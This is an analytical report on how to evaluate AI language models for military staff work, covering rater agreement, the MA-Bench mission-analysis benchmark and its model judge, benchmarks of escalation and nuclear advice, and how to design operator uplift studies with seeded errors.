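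But competent planners can also disagree because their profession has no agreed answer. One may accept a risk to the supply line to achieve surprise while another would not, and rewording the criterion will not settle that. If raters still disagree after clarifying the criterion and explaining their reasons to each other, they more likely disagree about planning itself than about what the criterion means.

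The right remedy for disagreement between graders depends on its cause. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for businesses, requires at least two graders who do not know the source of the output, with a third to adjudicate. A measure can count towards a decision only if agreement between graders (kappa) reaches 0.6; otherwise, the evaluators must revise the rubric. Revision is sensible when graders disagree because the rubric is poorly worded. When they disagree on the substance, the rule would push evaluators to replace "Is the risk acceptable?" with "Does the brief contain a section on risk?", which would raise kappa but measure something less useful.

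Marcoci and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen. Dropping the criterion on charts and other visual material improved the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Little was lost in that case, since the raters did not think visuals were critical to good reasoning. Removing the criterion called "makes accurate judgments and assessments" would also have made the rubric more internally consistent. Raters used that criterion, despite its name, to grade whether judgements were clear and unconditional, so a perfect score would not have meant the judgements were correct.

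High agreement between raters doesn't prove that a score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, because raters can all apply a bad rubric in the same way. One of Marcoci and colleagues' raters felt that "it rewarded just putting headings and separating information", and a model could learn to do that without reasoning any better. To test validity, evaluators need evidence from outside the rubric, such as whether highly rated intelligence reports made better predictions.

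### Three fighter pilots and fifteen answers

*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) shows what a very small panel can and cannot establish. The system, MATE, runs offline. It searches a manual for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which answers the pilot's question. Because the study could not disclose classified documents, it used one chapter of a published book on air combat instead.

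Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots took part, with an average of 6.7 years of operational experience and 933 flight hours. Dantas put five questions to the system with each of three small open-weight models. Each pilot then rated all 15 answers from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate). Most of the questions concerned the Fighting Wing, Double Attack and Loose Deuce, which are ways for two fighters to work together. The pilots' average ratings were:

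| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage of flying as a section | 4.67 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Advantages of Fighting Wing for new pilots | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Weaknesses of Fighting Wing | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| What Double Attack changed | 3.33 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| How Loose Deuce differs from Double Attack | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 |
| Average | 4.13 | 4.00 | 4.40 |

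Mistral's first place means little. Its answers received 66 points in total and Qwen's received 60, but the lead would have shrunk to one point if one pilot had marked each of Mistral's five answers a point lower. Dantas calls the results exploratory and says there were too few answers to compare the models statistically or to analyse agreement between the pilots meaningfully. The questions covered a single chapter, and he plans to use more pilots, questions and manuals. He does not report whether the pilots knew which model had written each answer.

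The question about the weaknesses of Fighting Wing is more informative. Every pilot gave every model a 3. Kappa would be undefined here, because observed and expected agreement are both perfect and the formula divides zero by zero. Because different models got the same score, Dantas suspects the problem was the search step they shared. The system selected five passages, but a length limit let only about three reach the model in full. The pilots also rated the relevance of the retrieved material 3.67, one of the lowest ratings. Giving the models the right passages and asking the pilots to score the new answers would test this explanation.

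All three pilots gave the system full marks for speed compared with searching the book by hand. These ratings were opinions, as the study did not time any manual searches.

The September paper by Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch also measured how long people took. Four image analysts took a ten-question test on radar and antenna fundamentals with the manual to hand. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. A similar offline system scored 8 in 7.1 minutes when it only had to give the letter of each answer. It took 20.3 minutes when it also had to justify its answers in a few lines, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for checking its work. This reduced its time advantage over the average analyst from 19.4 minutes to 6.2.

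The analysts then wrote a target report from a reconnaissance image, again without AI, and rated their workload, putting mental demand at 6 out of 7. Dantas and colleagues propose that the same analysts repeat the task with the assistant, rate their workload again and complete questionnaires about usability, trust and intention to use it. The analysts would then be operating the assistant, whereas the fighter pilots in the other study only gave ratings.

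The proposal has two weaknesses. The analysts have already done the task by hand by the time they use the assistant, so the second attempt might be easier because of practice. The planned measures also cover how the work feels to the analysts but not how accurate their reports are. Dantas and colleagues could measure accuracy by having other experts mark both sets of reports without knowing which ones the assistant had helped with.

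### The Pentagon's military-medicine exercise

Experts can also look for failures instead of scoring a fixed sample. In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office ran such an exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They tested three popular language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advisory chatbot.

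DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) gives the fullest account of the method. Volunteers wrote their own prompts, using fictional patients to simulate real situations in military medicine, and the organisers hid the models' identities. The volunteers were red-teaming the models, which means deliberately attacking them to find their weaknesses.

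The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that participants recorded more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these included demographic biases, but disclosed little else. Neither account gives the number of conversations or says how serious the findings were. Eight hundred problems would be alarming in 1,000 conversations but might not be in 100,000. Even a known rate would not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to find faults. Such an exercise can be a good way to uncover kinds of failure that nobody anticipated when writing a rubric.

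The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are more than two years old. Officials planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for testing future suppliers, and to write a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises. No comparable successor appears to have been made public by December 2026.

### What raters cannot show

Raters have a rubric to guide them and usually have more time than the officer who would use the output. But they may know less about the situation, and an officer who has followed a crisis for a week may spot a mistake that an outside expert would miss.

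Good prose can also lead raters to score an answer too highly. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small civilian study, people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. They often conflated criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers as credible when these were fluent, well organised and supported by plausible citations. The evaluators were not military specialists, who might do better within their own field. Specific pass/fail items should reduce the problem because the rater has to find a particular statement in the text, which a general quality rating does not require.

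Expert raters often do not know the correct answer. The planners who marked the MA-Bench sample had the rubric but not the packet of documents, so they could not check claims in a brief that the rubric did not cover. Even with the documents, nobody can find out whether a plan for an invented crisis would have worked. Experts can judge whether the plan follows doctrine and whether its reasoning is coherent, but they may all share the same mistaken assumption about the enemy. Evaluators can later check some staff products, such as estimates of how much fuel a convoy will need, against what happened. They can then see whether the estimates that experts rated higher were more accurate.

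## Automated benchmarks built and checked by military planners

Experts cannot mark everything that models write. MA-Bench, the mission analysis benchmark, required about 130,000 pass/fail verdicts to mark about a thousand briefs. Four planners gave 190 verdicts each, and a model judge gave the rest. The scores therefore depend on whether the planning experts wrote the right requirements and whether the judge applies them as a planner would.

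### From requirements to a score

The experts set each of the ten packets in a real place, with real countries as actors, and wrote between 74 and 170 requirements for each packet. They drew on joint doctrine, the packet itself, and documents that the models never see, such as the orders that subordinate commands would issue after the analysis. Each requirement covers a single point that a grader can check by reading the brief alone, and a brief gets no credit for its style or the order of its points.

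Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sort the requirements into three tiers according to where the answer comes from. For each of the 400 Tier 1 items, a single document states the answer, for example that the President has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. The 406 Tier 2 items combine several facts. The 451 Tier 3 items are planning judgements that no document contains. The boundaries are debatable. For example, the Gulf Guardian item on separating civilian protection from regime change is in Tier 3, although the packet states that the regime-change planning "must be held apart, in fact and in perception, from the protective operation".

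Each item also has a weight.

| Severity | Weight | Items | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 | 484 | Missing it breaks the analysis |
| Important | +5 | 536 | Missing it materially weakens the analysis |
| Slightly important | +2 | 80 | Useful detail |
| Detrimental | −5 | 82 | A mistake the staff could recover from |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | 75 | A mistake that partial credit must not offset |

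The negative items name specific mistakes. One penalises a brief that presents an attack's attribution to an Iranian proxy as confirmed, when the intelligence summary has only moderate confidence in it. The score is

S = (weight of positive items met − weight of mistakes made) / (weight of all positive items)

Suppose a rubric has three positive items, worth 9, 5 and 2, and a brief meets the first and third. The brief scores 11/16, or 0.69. If it also makes one critically detrimental mistake, it loses 9 points and scores 2/16, or 0.125. A brief that makes the mistake and meets none of the positive items scores −9/16, or −0.56.

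One mistake lowers the score much less in a full rubric, where the positive items are worth about 720 points per scenario on average. A critically detrimental mistake then lowers the score by only about 0.0125. Partial credit is not supposed to offset such a mistake, but meeting one more critically important item cancels it exactly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore publish the number of mistakes separately, and a force choosing a model should look at both that number and the score.

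### What the models scored

Each of the twenty models received the whole packet in one prompt, with instructions to cover twelve parts of a mission analysis in no more than 3,000 words. The developers discarded any text beyond that limit. They collected three or five briefs per scenario from each model and averaged the results. Six of the twenty models appear below.

| Model | Score | Items right | Mistakes per brief |
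|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.574 | 62% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.540 | 58% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | 56% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 53% | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.428 | 49% | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.302 | 38% | 4.5 |

With only ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the benchmark can separate the best models from the worst but not models ranked next to each other. GPT-6 Astra came fifth but made the fewest mistakes, so a commander who worried more about wrong statements than about omissions might prefer it to the top-ranked model.

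Claude Fable 5.1 ranked low largely because its provider's content filter cut off nine of its fifty briefs, including all five for one scenario. The developers scored the truncated briefs as they were delivered. Without them, the model scores 0.510, level with Claude Opus 5. The original, lower score is relevant to a staff that has to use the model as sold, while 0.510 is relevant to a force that can get the filter changed.

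Across the main runs, models met 58 per cent of the positive items in Tier 1, 49 per cent in Tier 2 and 33 per cent in Tier 3. They did best at stating what the force must and must not do (72 per cent) and worst at identifying the information the commander would need for later decisions (31 per cent). *WARBENCH* (2026), another military benchmark, argues for testing legal and ethical limits because measures such as enemy casualties or captured territory can reward attrition. MA-Bench suggests that models can usually report such limits, but does not show whether they would respect them when drafting courses of action.

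Omissions accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the failed positive items, and incorrect or unsupported statements for under 2 per cent. These figures come from a keyword search of the judge's explanations, which left 28 per cent of the failures unclassified.

Some omissions matter more than others. In one Gulf Guardian brief, Claude Opus 5 wrote of "willing regional partners" without naming the seven governments that the packet lists. It cited the relevant paragraph three times but still failed the item. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that a staff that had to call the embassies would need the names. However, an officer with the packet open could find them in a minute, whereas a missing judgement about risk is much harder to recover. Another of the model's briefs for the same scenario named all seven, so the completeness of a brief also depends on the run.

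The word limit explains some of the gaps too. A rubric has 110 positive items on average, which leaves about 27 words for each. Of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs, 27 ran over the limit and lost their endings. When the developers removed the limit, scores rose by about 0.10 on average, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699. The limit is defensible because real staff briefs are about that long and scores correlated much more strongly with length without it. But it means the benchmark tests how well a model chooses what to leave out as well as how well it understands the packet.

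### Checking the judge against planners

The judge, GPT-5.6, receives the brief and the rubric but not the packet. It lists each rubric item that the brief fails, with a reason and either a quotation or a note of what is missing. Items it does not list count as passes.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose this judge by comparing several candidates' marks with those of four planners who held credentials in joint military education. The planners worked independently, with the same information as the judge, and marked nineteen items on each of ten briefs. To qualify, a judge had to agree with the planners' majority at least as well as the planners agreed with one another.

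Agreement among the planners was only 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa), and they split two against two on 26 of the 190 items. On the other 164, the judge agreed with the majority 78 per cent of the time (kappa 0.54).

That does not make the judge more reliable than a planner. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks, and the 0.54 leaves out the 26 most contested items. A fairer test sets one planner aside at a time and compares both that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. On this test the planners averaged 0.52 and the judge 0.46. The developers also used the same 190 items to choose the judge and its prompt, so the judge's agreement with planners on new briefs might be somewhat lower.

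Agreement varied with the kind of item.

| Severity | Items with a majority | Kappa, judge against majority |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 51 | 0.49 |
| Important | 47 | 0.65 |
| Slightly important | 24 | 0.83 |
| Detrimental | 20 | 0.37 |
| Critically detrimental | 22 | 0.21 |

Agreement between the planners and the judge was weakest on the most serious mistakes. The graders' notes suggest that the wording confused people. On a negative item, "pass" means that the brief made the mistake, which is the reverse of what most graders would expect. Taken literally, the verdicts mean that the planners found a critically detrimental mistake in 2 of the 22 cases, while the judge did in 10. If that reading is right, the judge may be penalising briefs for mistakes that planners do not see, and the mistake counts would be too high. But some planners may have written "fail" to mean that the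 brief had made the mistake. The developers corrected thirteen negative items before marking the benchmark. Repeating the planner test on the corrected items would show whether the wording was the problem.

Earlier research that Epstein reviews found that model judges can also favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text they wrote themselves. The last is a concern for MA-Bench because GPT-5.6 marks briefs by other GPT models, including two of its own variants. To check for this bias, the developers had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark every brief again and Claude Opus 5 mark a subset. No judge favoured its own family by more than 0.03, and all three ranked the models in nearly the same order.

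The model judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.61 to 0.70) more than the planners did. Models may apply a rubric more consistently than people, but they may also share a reading of it that planners do not. Claude Opus 5 agreed well with the other two judges but poorly with the planners' majority (0.34), so agreement between model judges cannot replace a check against people.

### Whether a higher score means a better analysis

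The planner test shows that the judge applies the rubric roughly as planners do, but it does not show that the rubric rewards the right things. Testing the rubric itself would require planners to read whole briefs alongside the packet and say which ones a commander should use. They might prefer a brief that identifies the decision most important to the operation over one that scores higher by listing more partners, units and dates. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they would need such ratings to show that a higher score means a better mission analysis.

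Without human-written briefs for comparison, nobody knows whether 62 per cent is a poor result. The models are far behind if a competent staff would get 90 per cent of the items right within 3,000 words. If the staff would get only 60 per cent, the best model already matches them, and the rubric contains more than a brief of that length can cover. The developers estimate that a planning team would need a week or more to write one brief, and they spent their experts' time on the rubrics instead. Even a few human briefs would provide a reference point for the models' scores.

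*EuroExec* (2026), a civilian benchmark of 413 executive decision tasks, shows the value of a human baseline. Experts solved more than 90 per cent of the tasks, so the tasks were feasible, but the best models solved only about half. The paper also compares human scores with those of a model judge. On a five-point scale, people gave Fable 5 a score of 4.14 and GLM-5.2 a score of 3.41, while the judge gave them 4.54 and 3.22. Both ranked Fable 5 higher, but the gap was nearly twice as wide in the judge's scores. A buyer deciding whether a better model is worth a higher price needs to know the size of that gap as well as the ranking.

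### How much freedom to give a judge

An October 2026 experiment by Epstein showed that a judge's instructions also affect how stable its verdicts are. It used 378 player actions from nine games. The scripted exercise was about AI agents that broke into a company's servers, not military planning. Each player states the odds that an action will work, the judge sets a target, and a die roll decides the outcome. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the judge's ruling changed.

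In one case a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could choose its own numbers, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

A rerun changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when judges adjusted the rulebook's number and 14 to 16 per cent when they judged freely. When a model from another company replaced one judge, the share of outcomes that changed was only about 3 percentage points higher than in a rerun, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

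Totals can hide this instability. A panel of four model judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. Conclusions that depend on a few verdicts are the most likely to be affected. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and its count changed every time a judge was rerun. MA-Bench's overall scores rest on thousands of verdicts and should be more stable, but its highest mistake rate, 59 per cent for the part on decision points, comes from 54 verdicts on one item in one scenario.

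The judges also never reported low confidence in any of the panel's 1,511 rulings, although they had that option and it would have counted as "not sure". MA-Bench's judge cannot report low confidence, so its verdicts do not show which items planners would disagree about.

MA-Bench's written pass conditions leave its judge less freedom than Epstein's free judges had, and rerunning the judge on the planners' sample barely changed its agreement with the planners. But Epstein notes that nobody has yet repeated the experiment on rubric marking. Epstein's experiment also had no correct answers, so it measured stability rather than accuracy. A judge that always repeated a wrong number from the rulebook would still be perfectly stable.

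### Benchmarks without a right answer

Writing a rubric requires some agreement about what a good answer contains. Experts may not agree on whether a state should use force, so some benchmarks record what models tend to recommend without marking it right or wrong. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), produced at CSIS with the company Scale AI, takes this approach. Postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Substituting different countries produced 66,473 multiple-choice questions. In one scenario, a state that has declared a border treaty void can either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area.

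The seven models, all from 2024, differed most on escalation. When threatening force was also an option, Llama 3.1 8B chose to use force 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama 3.1 70B. With only two options, three models advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The options offered also affected the models' answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models when it had two options, but mostly chose to threaten force when that was an option. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) added DeepSeek V3 in an updated version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, and found it among the more escalatory models.

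Such a test can show a staff that a model tends to favour force, or that its advice changes with the country it is advising. Neither result proves that the advice is wrong, because force may be justified in some scenarios and countries face different situations.

The same group has since tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Part of this variation is expected, because the researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Even so, two officers who ask the same model the same question may get different advice.

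On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest rate of any country. The older benchmark found that models gave the United States more forceful advice than China or Russia, and that finding therefore does not extend to nuclear weapons. In some cases the difference may reflect a state's real policy. For example, the models' explanations of their advice to China sometimes cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

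Multiple-choice questions can also hide the answer a model would otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation. Military officers reviewed some of the benchmark's scenarios and judged all of those valid. No officers answered the questions, so this benchmark has no human baseline either.

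A model's behaviour can also change with time pressure. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises, on an escalation scale where 725 stands for an expanded nuclear campaign. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. A benchmark that tested only the open-ended version would have made the model look restrained.

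### Human players as a baseline

When a question has no known right answer, a model's answers can still be compared with people's. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a wargame about a US-China crisis near Taiwan. The teams advised the US President and chose from 21 actions over two moves. In the scenario, an AI-enabled weapon misfired between the moves and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game.

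The researchers found no significant difference between people and GPT-3.5 in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But this count gives ordering domestic intelligence work the same weight as opening fire. Although GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions, it became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its instructions included the President's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

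The models were also poor at imitating a team. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. These models are now outdated, and Lamparth and colleagues expected later ones to produce better discussions.

Newer work has not settled how closely current models match experts. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six more recent models with groups of students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, roughly the same as the models' second-round results.

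The students were not experts, so a model's choice is not worse just because it differs from theirs. The study does not report how often two groups of students would have agreed in the same role. If they would have matched only a third of the time, the models' second-round results would look ordinary. Having several groups play each role would show how often students agree.

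## How tests measure operators working with a system

A model starts afresh each time testers give it the same packet, but an officer who has analysed the packet once remembers it. Officers also tire, differ in skill and may work more carefully when someone is watching. A test that includes people therefore needs controls that a benchmark does not. Its result applies only to operators with similar training who use the same software for similar work.

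Testers also have to record how people reached their decisions. A crew that checks every recommendation and a crew that accepts everything may both score 95 per cent with a good system, but only the first crew can catch the system's mistakes when it starts making them.

### The Pentagon's framework

The main official method in the United States is the 2024 framework for human-systems integration testing from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises the framework's thirteen concepts. These concepts follow the observe-orient-decide-act loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The table gives the main tasks for testers.

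| Stage of the loop | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Find out whether operators can predict the system's behaviour and know its limits; measure their awareness of the situation without relying on their own ratings; measure how explanations affect their decisions |
| Decide | Compare operators' trust with the system's performance in different conditions; measure workload in normal and abnormal conditions; run free-play exercises in which unexpected behaviour can appear |
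| Act | Review which tasks go to the person and which to the machine; evaluate usability; assess training |

Operators should try the system early and often, starting with mock-ups of the screens. During development, testers examine usability one subsystem at a time. In operational testing, they examine the whole system and check whether operators still understand the information when workload suddenly rises. Testing continues after fielding, partly because operators often become less engaged as a system takes over their tasks. The Department of Defense's policy *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) had already called for actual operators to run scenarios from end to end in tests during development.

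The framework specifies what to measure more fully than how to measure it. Its developers found no ready-made measures for explanations or for unexpected behaviour that emerges in use, and several other concepts needed new questionnaires. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also describes measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

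No replacement for the 2024 framework appears to have come out by December 2026. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *Testing and Evaluation* page links to that framework and lists no successor. Congress has ordered a standardised framework for assessing AI models in a provision reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*. The new framework is due by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. It may add to the 2024 framework or replace it.

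A larger gap concerns language models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can interpret a system's actions and can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. But the manual excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, and the 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems also leaves it to later editions. Testers can still use most measures of operators, because these do not depend on the kind of model.

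### Decision quality and time

When a task has a known answer, such as identifying tracks in a radar simulator, testers record each decision and compare it with the truth. Tasks without a known answer need expert scorers, who may disagree. The outcome of a single wargame is a poor substitute for expert scoring because a bad plan can succeed by luck.

Testers should count decision time from the moment the information arrives, including the time operators spend writing prompts and checking answers, and should interpret it together with accuracy. In the Brazilian pilot by Dantas and colleagues, the only analyst who scored below 10 on the test was the fastest, at 15 minutes. The other three took 23, 26 and 42 minutes. Four people are too few to show a trend, but an AI system could save time simply because its users check less. Testers can guard against this by fixing the time and comparing quality,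 or by fixing the required quality and comparing the time taken to reach it.

### Workload

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland introduced in 1988. After a task, operators rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also say which of these mattered more, and testers weight the ratings accordingly. The "raw" version is a simple average of the ratings.

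Dantas and colleagues used the raw version for their analysts' target report. The average was 4.2 out of 7, just above the midpoint of 4. It combined the high mental demand with a performance rating of 2.0, which on that scale means the analysts thought they had done well. A single average can hide a real change, because it would stay the same if an assistant cut mental demand by two points and raised frustration by two.

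Workload ratings depend on memory and on each person's idea of what counts as hard. Manual 5000.101 also calls for physiological measurements. Heart rate and pupil size are common choices, but fear also raises heart rate and light changes pupil size. Test planners should specify whether "workload" refers to the operator or the system, because the manual also uses the word for how much work the system can handle. Lower operator workload is not always better, since an operator with very little to do may stop paying attention.

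### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The best-known way to measure it is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers freeze a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions such as which aircraft are still unidentified and which will enter the no-fly zone first. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records.

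Freezing a test to question operators interrupts their work, and the questions may teach them what to watch for. The method also tests memory, although an operator who has forgotten a track's altitude may only need to glance at the screen. Testers can instead leave the display on and time the answers, but answering then adds to the operators' workload. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easy but much less useful, because they cannot report what they failed to notice. Under the Pentagon's framework, testers should therefore use more than self-report, but should not promise additional measures without the resources to carry them out.

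The technique works better for radar screens than for staff work, but testers could adapt it. They might take the Gulf Guardian draft away from the officer and ask which reports were unconfirmed, or which assumption would ruin the plan if false. They must score the answers against the packet, because an officer who has read only the AI's draft may know it well and still understand the crisis poorly.

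### Usability

Testers watch operators perform assigned tasks and record completions, errors and requests for help. They usually add a questionnaire, such as the ten-statement System Usability Scale or the shorter UMUX-Lite, which Dantas and colleagues plan to use. Its two statements cover whether the tool meets the user's needs and whether it is easy to use.

Operators can rate a system highly and still make bad decisions with it. A button that approves a whole draft with one click is very easy to use, but it also lets officers skip the checks. Ratings given after an hour's trial also provide little evidence about a tool that officers will use on night shifts for months.

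### Stated trust and actual reliance

Trust is an operator's belief about the system, and reliance is what the operator does with the system. Questionnaires measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable". To measure reliance, testers need a record of the operator's decisions.

Some tests have the operator commit to an answer before seeing the advice and answer again afterwards. If an officer first estimates that a convoy will need 40 hours, the system says 60 and the officer settles on 55, the officer has moved 15 of a possible 20 hours towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.75. For yes-or-no recommendations, testers count how often operators accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Testers need the first answer because an officer who agrees with the system might have reached the same conclusion without it. But committing to an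 answer first may make people think harder than they would at work, in which case the test overstates how independent they are.

Operators' trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. An officer who distrusts a system may accept its advice because time is short and there is no other source. Another may trust it but check every line because regulations require it or because the officer will be blamed for a mistake. A questionnaire also measures trust in the system in general, while reliance varies from case to case. Someone who rates their trust at five out of seven might follow the system on fuel estimates and ignore it on enemy intentions. People may also give higher ratings when the developer is in the room.

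When operators' reliance on a system doesn't match the trust they report in a questionnaire, reliance better predicts the decisions they will make. The questionnaire can still help explain those decisions. If operators follow a system they say they distrust, giving them more time to check its output will probably help more than training them further in its weaknesses.

### An uplift study, step by step

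CSIS calls its proposed comparison of work with and without AI an uplift study. It likens such studies to randomised trials in medicine and suggests measuring the reduction in decision time and errors. The design below would suit mission analysis. All its figures are invented.

The testers first write down what they will measure and how they will score it, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure later. They prepare two packets, A and B, and have a separate group of officers analyse both without AI to check that they are equally hard. Everyone in the study then trains on the system until they reach a set standard. In the sessions without AI, officers keep the search tools and templates they normally use, because taking those away would exaggerate the system's benefit.

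Next, the testers assign officers at random to four groups.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Packet A without AI | Packet B with AI |
| 2 | Packet A with AI | Packet B without AI |
| 3 | Packet B without AI | Packet A with AI |
| 4 | Packet B with AI | Packet A without AI |

The order matters because people improve with practice. Suppose the AI adds 10 points to an officer's score and practice adds 6 in the second session. If everyone worked without the AI first, the AI would appear to add 16 points. In the balanced design, half the officers show a difference of 16 and half a difference of 4, and the average is the correct 10. Balancing does not correct the result if officers learn a method from the AI and keep using it when they work without the AI, which would make the AI's benefit look too small. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this problem but uses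 half the data.

The study also needs a system-alone arm, in which the software does the same task with no operator. For example, officers might score 70 without AI and 80 with it. If the system alone scores 88, officers using it are scoring 8 points lower than it does by itself, and the testers should look at how they handle its advice. If the system alone scores 65, the officers and the system are each contributing something the other lacks. Without this arm, both cases look like the same 10-point gain. The arm is useful even where the law would never allow the system to decide by itself, because it shows where the losses occur.

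With a chat assistant, testers can give the software the whole packet with a standard prompt and score its answers, then separately score the answers each officer received. They can attribute any gap between the two scores to how officers ask questions, and any gap between the answers officers received and their final decisions to how they judge those answers.

Testers also insert wrong advice on purpose, known as seeded errors. If each operator sees 20 recommendations from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, about 36 per cent of operators will see no mistakes (0.95²⁰), and the test could not show whether they can reject bad advice. An operator who accepted everything would still score 95 per cent on average. The testers might instead make 4 of the 20 recommendations wrong, copying mistakes the system has made before, because absurd errors would make the operators look more vigilant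 than they are. For a mission analysis, the seeded errors should include omissions.

Seeding errors lowers the trial score, so testers have to adjust it for normal use. Suppose operators face a two-way choice and 20 per cent of the system's advice in the trial is wrong. If they accept 95 per cent of right advice and reject 60 per cent of wrong advice, they score 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. With the system's normal error rate of 5 per cent, they would score 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.93. This assumes that they stay equally alert when errors are rare, which is doubtful. If they then rejected only 20 per cent of wrong advice, they would score 0.91. Testing a second group with fewer seeded errors would show how much alertness falls.

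Finally, experts score the briefs without knowing which ones the AI helped to write. The testers first put every brief into the same template, because the layout can reveal that the AI helped.

### What a clean record proves

If operators and a system working together have a true error rate of q, and their decisions are independent, the chance that they make 60 decisions without a mistake is (1 − q)⁶⁰. At an error rate of 5 per cent, this is 0.046, so about one in twenty such teams would complete the test without a mistake.

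In general, testers find the highest error rate that is still plausible by setting the chance of n clean decisions to 0.05:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If operators make no mistakes in n test decisions, the 95 per cent upper bound on their error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Sixty decisions without a mistake therefore give a bound of 5 per cent. At that rate, a staff making 1,000 decisions a day would make 50 mistakes a day. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent requires 300 decisions without a mistake, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent requires 3,000. A single mistake in 60 decisions raises the bound from 5 per cent to nearly 8 per cent.

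The right n is the number of chances to fail in the way that matters. If only 6 of the 60 recommendations were wrong and the operators caught all 6, the upper bound on the share of errors they miss is 39 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 50 per cent here, because it is inaccurate for small numbers.)

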